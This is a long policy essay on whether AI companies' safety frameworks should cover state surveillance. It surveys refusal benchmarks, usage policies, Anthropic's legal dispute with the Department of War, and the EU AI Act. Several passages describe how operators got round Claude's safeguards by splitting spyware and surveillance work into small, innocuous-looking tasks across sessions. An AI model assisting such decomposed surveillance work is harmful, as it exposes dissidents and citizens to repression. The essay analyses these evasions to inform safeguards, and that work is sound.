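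OpenAI has put manipulation back on a list of risks, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers, so it has described no level of ability that would delay a model's release. It also says that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

The uncertainty does not fully explain why OpenAI published no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it wrote three of them, with descriptions and examples. It could have published provisional ones for manipulation too.

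Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants.

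Google DeepMind (2026) later described one of these studies. Participants used a source other than AI, talked to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or talked to one with such an instruction. The researchers then measured the participants' attitudes and behaviour, and debriefed them. Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory, but it based its testing of Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are therefore about equally unsure how to define the danger, but only Google DeepMind has responded by building a threshold and a test.

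This precedent supports covering surveillance because it shows that a company can include a harm to democracy in its framework before deciding how to measure it. It also shows how weak such an inclusion can be. The comparison is limited, though, because manipulation depends on a skill that improves with better models and that researchers can observe in a conversation. In a surveillance system, the model may never talk to the people it harms, and a more advanced model may add little.

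### Reasons for a short list

The companies defend their narrow scope mainly as a way to set priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want to concentrate on the worst risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance, and it leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility and safety practices.

Priorities matter because a framework can seriously disrupt a company's work. In summer 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in mid-August. A company that had to consider such steps for every social harm would probably either stop releasing models or stop taking the steps seriously.

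Surveillance also creates a practical problem that the companies do not mention. If the threshold were the ability to transcribe, translate and classify, every current model would cross it, including many that people can download for free. The company would learn nothing from the test, and holding back a model would achieve little. This is the best argument against simply adding a row for surveillance to the existing tables, but it does not justify leaving the risk out, since the companies could use a different kind of trigger.

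Critics doubt that the companies are only setting priorities. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies downgraded particular risks just as their systems approached them. This worry applies more to persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its list of risks, than to surveillance, which was never on the list.

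thezvi objects to the whole method of listing specific, measurable threats. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", and the second replaced it with a promise to revise the document as new risks become known. For thezvi this reverses the purpose of a preparedness policy, which is to look for dangers before anyone can describe them in detail. Surveillance is a different sort of omission. People have understood it for decades, and it fails OpenAI's criteria partly because it is so familiar.

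Kasirzadeh accepts that the frameworks are an advance and suggests filling their gaps by revising them with a wider range of experts, adding separate frameworks for broader threats, or placing them within binding regulation. A separate framework would answer the companies' worry about dilution, because it could have its own triggers and responses for matters such as police contracts, distinct from those for threats such as new pathogens.

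Companies could also keep a single framework and change how they choose risks for it. In the August draft of METR's template, the developer weighs several factors, including the potential effect on society at scale, how quickly the harm develops and how easily people can remedy it. A slow or partly reversible harm can still qualify if it is serious enough in other ways, whereas OpenAI's pass-or-fail criteria would exclude it. But METR's factors also include whether the risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities, and that would still weigh against including a system for sorting messages.

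## Can a surveillance threshold be measured?

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, but a test for surveillance risk could measure three things. Ability is whether a model can do a task, such as sorting a million messages by the writer's opinion of the government. Compliance is whether the model does the task when someone asks. Uplift is how much the model adds to what that user could already do at a given scale.

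A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A free open-weight model may sort messages well and never refuse, yet give no uplift to a security service that already has a model just as good. A frontier model may be able to do the same work but refuse. Uplift also varies with the user's existing resources and the size of the job, so even a ministry with no engineers gains little if it only wants to read ten letters.

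To cross a capability threshold, a model must have a certain ability and usually must also provide uplift, meaning that it helps people do more than they could without it. Anthropic's weapons thresholds, for example, imply this comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists uplift trials among the evidence, alongside automated tests and probing by outside experts.

Whether a model complies with a request matters later, when the company judges its safeguards. If evaluators treated a refusal as an inability, they would underestimate what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its training. To avoid this, they can test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. But nearly all the published tests on surveillance and repression measure compliance or attitudes, so evaluators can't use them to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

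### How readily models help

In spring 2026 Hussain and Vincent put 55 plain-language requests to the free public version of ChatGPT, and it gave substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of them. For example, it specified hardware for running face recognition on 500 cameras at once, and wrote a program that silently logs a Telegram group and ranks its ten most influential accounts. It helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, but only two of the seven about automated systems that score people and trigger consequences. In one answer, ChatGPT said it could not help suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would combine cameras, phone records and social media to find protest organisers.

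Hussain and Vincent chose the prompts to characterise what ChatGPT could produce, not to estimate a rate, so the result does not mean that it helps with 60% of surveillance requests. They point out that the range of possible requests is effectively unbounded, so a rate would describe only their own set of prompts. One person scored the answers, and OpenAI's website did not show which model had produced them.

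*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 prompts in seven categories, covering 34 countries. A classifier judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. On the 98 surveillance prompts, with no attempt to trick the models, Claude Sonnet 4 complied 6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10% and GPT-4o 16%. Small open-weight models complied more often. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the Peer Review code, complied 25% of the time and Mistral 7B 36%. Surveillance was Claude's weakest category, and it complied with none of the requests on human rights violations or political manipulation.

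Hussain and Vincent ran ChatGPT's answers to their plain-language requests through the same classifier, which labeled 57% of the answers as fulfilling the request. That is higher than GPT-4o's 16% partly because the models and settings differed, but probably more because the prompts did. Pandey and colleagues excluded any request that could plausibly be innocent, while Hussain and Vincent included some that look like ordinary technical work.

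*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, deliberately varied the wording of requests. In March 2026 Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty, covering surveillance and other abuses of power, such as disinformation and attacks on judicial independence. At the easiest level, where the request is explicit, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, but Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

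At the hardest level, the model gets a routine programming task, and only the surrounding code reveals what the software is for. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared a sample of those scores with human ratings.

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured the attitudes of 17 models, rather than the assistance they give, using 15 social science questionnaires, 120 invented dilemmas and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. Every model gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to the questionnaires, but far fewer in the realistic tasks. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator made 15 of the 17 more authoritarian, and a government that deploys a model can write that instruction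 itself. But a model's attitudes reveal little about how useful it would be to a security service, because a model that expresses democratic opinions can still translate a dissident's posts for the police.

Some refusals serve repression. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused political requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about other places. They were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people organise. A test that counted every refusal on a political topic as caution would give a model credit for refusing to help protesters organise.

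| Test | Models | What it scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Vincent | ChatGPT, version undisclosed | Whether an answer gives substantive surveillance guidance | 33 of 55 plain-language requests |
| SocialHarmBench | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five small open-weight models | Whether an answer fulfils an openly harmful request | 6% to 36% on surveillance |
| Dictatorship Eval | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 | How far a model resists, on a five-point scale | Wide differences on direct requests; almost no resistance in code |
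| AuAu | 17, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and several Russian models | Authoritarian attitudes in answers | High on questionnaires, much lower on realistic tasks |

Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes a later round of the Dictatorship Eval with 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Anthropic's own testing includes a measure based on Hall's work, "Undermining liberal democracy", which covers politically motivated government surveillance. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessors. Hall wants future scenarios to stay secret so that companies can't train their models on them.

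Anthropic also has multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance, which it updated for Claude Sonnet 5. It reports these under its safeguards and usage policy, so a poor score would not cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. There appear to be no published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models on any of the public tests.

### Harmless parts of a harmful system

Refusal tests usually give the model a request whose purpose is visible. A security service can hide its purpose by asking for the parts of a surveillance system separately. It might ask the model to translate a post, sort 100 complaints by topic and anger, decide whether two records belong to the same person, and summarise a file. A city council handling complaints about rubbish collection could make the same four requests. The security service's own software can then attach the answers to names and addresses and pass the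 list to the police.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that an operator apparently working for S2T, a commercial surveillance company, had sent Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning. A market researcher might ask for much the same information. But the project also sorted users into supporters and opponents of their government and prepared more than 255 fake accounts, which made its purpose clearer.

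Dividing the work can also hide tasks that are harmful in themselves. Another operator used Claude to develop spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over several sessions.

Better training might fix part of this problem. In Hall's programming tests the purpose was visible in the code, and Hall thinks developers could train models to recognise it. But training can't help if the model's input doesn't reveal the purpose, as when a service divides the steps among several accounts and models. Hall acknowledges that the same request can come from legitimate public administration or from a repressive state, and that refusing everything open to misuse would make a model useless to most institutions.

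A model could therefore refuse every request in SocialHarmBench and still do most of the language processing in a system that monitors 10 million people. Developers could catch some of these cases by testing whole projects instead of individual requests, but they would also have to count how often the model wrongly refused the city council.

### A test of uplift

Hussain and Vincent suggest asking whether an answer gives the user a meaningful advantage over information available elsewhere, which they consider more useful than asking whether the model complied. They agree that much of what ChatGPT told them already exists in manuals and forums, but argue that it helps by combining and adapting the material. They expect this to matter more to a state with limited technical capacity than to a skilled surveillance engineer. They leave a comparison with ordinary web search to future work.

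Real operations give some idea of the uplift. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. But these cases have no control group. Anthropic reports that one Chinese office now does the work of many teams, but does not say how many investigations those teams previously completed or how accurate they were.

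A controlled experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would invent a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 of them members of a fictional banned movement, and generate everyone's messages, posts, call records and movements in several languages. A real town would have far fewer dissidents, but the experiment needs this many because analysts without AI would each get through only a few dozen files. With a realistic number, those files would include too few members for researchers to measure how many the analysts missed.

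The researchers would then assign analysts at random to four groups of 20 and give each analyst ten hours to find members of the movement. Every group would have older tools, such as keyword search and simple classifiers. The first group would have only these tools. The second would also have the best free open-weight model, the third a helpful-only version of the new frontier model, and the fourth the frontier model with its normal safeguards. The comparison includes a free model because, Klein told Axios, some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and enforcement caused them too much trouble.

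The experiment would measure the number of people covered per analyst-hour, the cost per person and the error rate. A person would count as covered only when the analyst had compiled a file listing that person's main contacts and judged whether that person was a member. Otherwise an analyst could count the whole town as covered by declaring everyone innocent without investigating. The error rate would have to include both innocent people flagged and members missed.

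The invented results below for the first three groups, with analysts paid $20 an hour, show how researchers might read such a test.

| | Older tools only | With free model | With new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered per analyst-hour | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Labour cost per person | $4.00 | $0.04 | $0.025 |
| Computing cost per person | Negligible | $0.01 | $0.025 |
| Total cost per person | $4.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
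| Innocent people wrongly flagged | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Members missed | 20% | 20% | 15% |

Suppose the threshold were a tenfold increase in coverage with no rise in errors. The frontier model covers 160 times as many people as older tools but 1.6 times as many as the free model, so it would cross the threshold only if the older tools were the baseline. The company would have to choose the baseline before running the test, because that choice could decide the result.

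Measuring only coverage would also miss the frontier model's main contribution in this example, which is accuracy. In a country of 10 million, cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 1% would spare about 100,000 innocent people from being flagged. But it would also give the police a more useful list, which could make repression more effective.

The fourth group would show how much the safeguards achieve. If its analysts covered far fewer people than those with the helpful-only version, that would show that refusals are a real obstacle. But if they soon learned to ask for each part of the job separately, the two groups would cover similar numbers of people, however well the model had scored on refusal tests.

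### What the test would miss

If the test compares models with older tools, most current models might already pass, because even the cheapest can read messages in bulk. The test would be more informative for tasks that remain difficult, such as investigating one person in depth.

A ten-hour exercise in reading files would also miss help with engineering, such as the help the consultant in Mali got from Claude in building a surveillance platform. A second experiment could give programmers the same specification, with and without the model, and measure how long they took to produce a working system. Frontier models might still have a clear advantage over free ones at this kind of work.

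Synthetic data would probably make the error rates look too low. The researchers know every correct answer because the fictional movement has a membership list, but no such list exists for disloyalty. Real people also change how they write when they suspect they are being watched. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. The model scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets instead of people and seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models.

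Tests of a public model may also underestimate what powerful users can get from AI. Hall warns that such tests can't reveal what someone inside a government or an AI company could do with special access. The helpful-only group would show what the model can do without safeguards, but not who has such a version or how they use it.

The test also would not measure the customer's power to act. The analysts would have all the records from the start, while a real agency might need a court order to get them. A high score would not show whether the agency could arrest anyone or whether a judge could stop it.

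## Usage policies and contracts as the main safeguard

Companies rely on their usage policies and contracts to decide whether to sell a model to a particular agency, a decision that even a good surveillance test could not settle. Anthropic, for example, leaves concerns outside its Responsible Scaling Policy to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

### What the rules forbid

Companies revise their usage rules often. The table summarises the wording in force at the end of 2025.

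| Company | Surveillance and profiling | Censorship | Policing | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of people's location or communications without consent; no secret scoring of their trustworthiness | No identifying content for a government to censor | No predictive policing, sentencing decisions or police work that impairs civil liberties | Adjusted terms for selected agencies, such as for foreign intelligence analysis |
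| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling with private information without authorisation; no social scoring | Only a general ban on interfering with human rights | No live biometric identification in public; no crime prediction based solely on profiling | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No separate clause | No unsupervised automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas | A general exception where public benefits outweigh the harm |
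| Meta (Llama models) | No espionage; no inferring sensitive information unless the law allows it | No separate clause | No separate clause | US national security agencies and their contractors, since November 2024 |
| xAI | A general ban on violating privacy | No separate clause | No separate clause | None written into the policy |

Anthropic's rules were the most specific and the only ones that mentioned government censorship. Meta's clause offered little protection against a hostile state because it depended on local law, which such a state can change. None of the rules depended on the number of people affected, so a husband who tracks his wife and a ministry that tracks a province break the same clause. The wording doesn't require the company to treat the ministry's case more seriously.

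### How companies enforce them

Enforcement usually begins with automated classifiers that scan conversations for signs of misuse. They may block an answer or refer the account to investigators, who review the user's other activity and look for accounts belonging to the same operation. The company can then ban the accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the surveillance cases described earlier. With business customers, the company also relies on contracts that let it suspend service and require resellers to pass the rules on to their own customers.

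Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to its usage policy.

Automatic safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this.

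### Where enforcement stops

Most of these protections disappear on a classified network. The US Department of War uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Lin found that Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy there is therefore "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst used Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would learn of it only if somebody told the company.

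A model trained to refuse a task may still refuse it, whatever network it runs on. But Anthropic cannot change the model after delivering it. It can only offer a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

Resellers put another company between the developer and the user. The department got Claude through partner platforms, and the partners, rather than the department, agreed to the usage policy. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with one partner, Palantir, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president. Asking the reseller is the obvious way to check whether a customer is following the rules. The department later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the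 use.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Meta can publish rules for Llama, but someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account that Meta could monitor or close. Meta can only enforce the licence in court, which is unlikely to deter a foreign security service.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the department were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

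In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

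On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it, and he publicly refused on 26 February.

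The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

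#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older one, section 3252, lets the department keep a supplier out of its national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a broader power to exclude products, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

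| | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders; the section 3252 label | The label under the 2018 law |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Does Anthropic meet it? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected criticism | The department acted on a refused contract term |
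| Result | Label and orders unlawful | Label stands |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, the government argued that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. She cited as further evidence the government's continuing discussions with Anthropic about work on Mythos, a newer model. She also found that the government had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to order a boycott by every defence contractor.

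The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the judges assumed Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that motive did not matter. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

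This reasoning further limits enforcement, because training is the only technical means Anthropic has of preventing a forbidden use on a classified network, and the majority counted that control as part of the supply chain risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns deceptive and subversive acts and that openly enforcing the terms of a contract is neither. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's definition, which could fit any supplier able and willing to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

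#### How the rulings fit together

The two courts' readings of the statutes are consistent. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. A company that is not an "adversary" under one law may still be able to "manipulate" its product under the other. As a result, the government cannot enforce Trump's ban across federal agencies or Hegseth's general boycott, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

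The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. Lin found that this advocacy motivated the punishment, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term did. The courts were examining different actions and records, but the same Secretary issued both formal designations in the same week.

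Neither court decided whether banning mass domestic surveillance is good policy, or required the department to accept the ban. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and her order lets agencies lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. So even Anthropic's victory protects only its right to refuse without illegal punishment, and the department can still buy a model from another company.

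#### Events since September

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that foreign terrorist organisations receive more procedural protection. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

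The government is contesting the California case too. It appealed Lin's preliminary order from March to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and according to news reports it was expected to fight the August ruling as well. Both cases could therefore continue for years. The label under the 2018 law remains in force until a court orders otherwise.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI published extracts from the contract over the next few days. The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

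The first published wording on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and tied that prohibition to existing law. Existing law lets the government buy location and browsing records without a warrant, so the clause did not clearly stop it from analysing those records with AI.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger wording in early March. The new clause prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and states that the department understands this prohibition to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its models under this contract without a further agreement.

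OpenAI obtained in writing something close to what Anthropic had wanted on purchased data. But the clause's reach still depends on the words "intentional" and "deliberate". Suppose an agency buys the location records of ten million phones to look for foreign spies, and uses a model to profile every owner so that it can rule most of them out. The agency could say that it was not deliberately monitoring the Americans among them. Critics also object that the clause applies "consistent with applicable laws", which may leave OpenAI without an independent right to forbid something the law permits. Outsiders cannot settle this from extracts of the contract.

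Amodei was much harsher, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published and Lin's order describes. But he was criticising a direct competitor, and he reportedly wrote the memo on 27 February, before the March changes.

OpenAI's defence relies heavily on how it delivers the models. It said it would run them only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI could detect a violation that Anthropic could not have seen on Claude Gov. A somewhat vaguer rule with monitoring might then protect people better than a clear rule without it. No public evidence yet shows how often OpenAI's safeguards have stopped a request from the department, or whether cleared staff can report a violation to anyone outside.

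It is also unclear why the department accepted a surveillance clause from OpenAI after refusing Anthropic's. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's clause restates the department's own reading of the law, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply regardless of what the law allowed.

### The case for leaving limits to elected officials

The government's main argument is about who has the authority to decide. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a department's budget, but nobody elected Amodei. The next head of an AI company might use the same power to block operations that most citizens support.

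In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects on practical grounds to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will work when they need it. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. That requirement would be unworkable during a missile attack.

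But that example concerns weapons, and the argument is less persuasive for mass domestic surveillance, which rarely needs a decision within minutes. Elections are also a weaker check when the public does not know about a surveillance programme, and the programme may target the people who would campaign against it. The officials who demanded "any lawful use" belong to the executive branch, which would carry out the surveillance. Congress had not voted to require AI companies to permit it.

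Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is about whether a term of sale is such a decision. When the government can choose among several good suppliers, one company's refusal restricts it very little and looks like an ordinary commercial choice. If every leading company refused the same use, they would together be setting national policy without a vote. That is a reason for legislators to set the limits, but until they do, it does not oblige a company to sell a service it considers dangerous.

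### Usage rules compared with framework commitments

The dispute also shows how differently companies treat usage rules and commitments in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic is the best example for comparing the two because its framework is detailed and the lawsuit made its dealings with one customer unusually public.

| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's usage rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability or usage threshold | A customer does something forbidden, and Anthropic finds out |
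| Testing | Capability and alignment tests for the models a Risk Report covers | Tests of whether the model refuses; little checking of a customer's whole project |
| Outside review | Required for some Risk Reports; an outside check of procedures about once a year | No equivalent in the framework |
| Public reporting | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions marked | Threat reports on cases the company selects |
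| Who can waive it | The board approves changes to the policy, which Anthropic publishes with a list of differences | Management can agree different terms with a customer |

What triggers a safeguard matters most for surveillance. Usage rules apply even to weak models. However, Anthropic can check a framework threshold before release, while it can catch usage violations only afterwards, often when it can no longer see how the model is being used.

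The difference in outside review is smaller than it may appear from the table. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic can also commission other reviews, and must do so if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. Still, reviewers of a Risk Report may publish their disagreements with the company. If reviewers of government contracts had the same right to publish, they could report how many agencies have special terms and which prohibitions the company has relaxed for them.

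Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework. But the framework has no surveillance threshold, so a contract to sort a country's messages could pass that review without anyone considering how it would affect the people who wrote them. The company might catch the problem under its usage policy, but the framework does not require it to report what it finds to the board or the public.

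The last row of the table shows the sharpest contrast. To weaken Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose the change, and the board would have to approve it in consultation with the trust. Amodei and Michael negotiated the department's usage terms by emailing each other draft contract language. Anthropic's leadership used its discretion to keep the surveillance ban at great cost. The company told the court that the challenged measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they returned. Another management team could have used the same discretion to drop the ban without publishing a change or holding a board vote.

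### Is this a sensible division of labour?

There is a good case for dealing with surveillance through usage rules, because they let a company judge the customer as well as the model. The company can ban one operator without withdrawing the model from everyone else, and it can change a rule within days when a new abuse appears. The developer was enforcing a usage rule in the clearest test so far of whether a developer would refuse a government over domestic surveillance.

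Usage policies and contracts work reasonably well when the AI company can monitor how a customer uses its model and has more power than the customer, as with small contractors and commercial surveillance firms on ordinary accounts. They work worst with national governments, which can do the most harm with mass surveillance. A government can get special terms, run the model where the company cannot monitor it, switch to a competitor, or punish a company that refuses.

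Frameworks would not remove those advantages. A company with a surveillance limit in its framework could still have lost the contract, and Hegseth could have designated it under the same law. But a framework could make a concession harder to hide. If it required a written risk assessment, board approval and a public notice to exempt a government from a surveillance ban, employees, legislators and journalists could object before the system was running.

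Companies have good reason to control surveillance through usage policies, because the danger lies in how the model is used, but their procedures for waiving and reviewing those policies are too lenient. They have not given a good reason why a rule that protects millions of people from their government should be easier to waive, and less open to outside review, than a rule about a dangerous model. A company could keep the rule in its usage policy and still require the board to approve any exemption for a customer with the power to arrest people.

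## What laws cover that company frameworks do not

A company can set terms only for its own customers, but a law can bind any police force or ministry that uses AI, including one that has downloaded a model for free. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many uses of AI as well as the models themselves.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties resemble a frontier safety framework, except that the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. The Act also bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk, including many in policing and border control. These bans and requirements depend on what people do with a system, so they can apply to software with only ordinary capabilities.

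### Banned and high-risk uses

The Act's rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025, with enforcement rules from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
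| Two new bans, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first. The delay includes systems used in biometrics, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Police therefore have 16 more months before the Act's rules on record-keeping and human oversight apply to their high-risk systems.

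Four of the original bans directly concern surveillance. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur stresses in *Prohibited practices* that a ban applies only when a system meets every condition in it.

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
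- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.
- **Face scraping.** Nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- **Live identification.** Police may not use AI to identify people at a distance in public places in real time, except in narrowly defined situations such as an imminent terrorist threat.

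Suppose a European police force used AI to read everyone's messages and score their loyalty. If a low score kept people off trains, the ban on social scoring would probably apply. The ban on crime prediction would be easier to avoid. It does not cover predictions about places, predictions of administrative offences, or systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Some countries treat joining a banned demonstration as an administrative offence.

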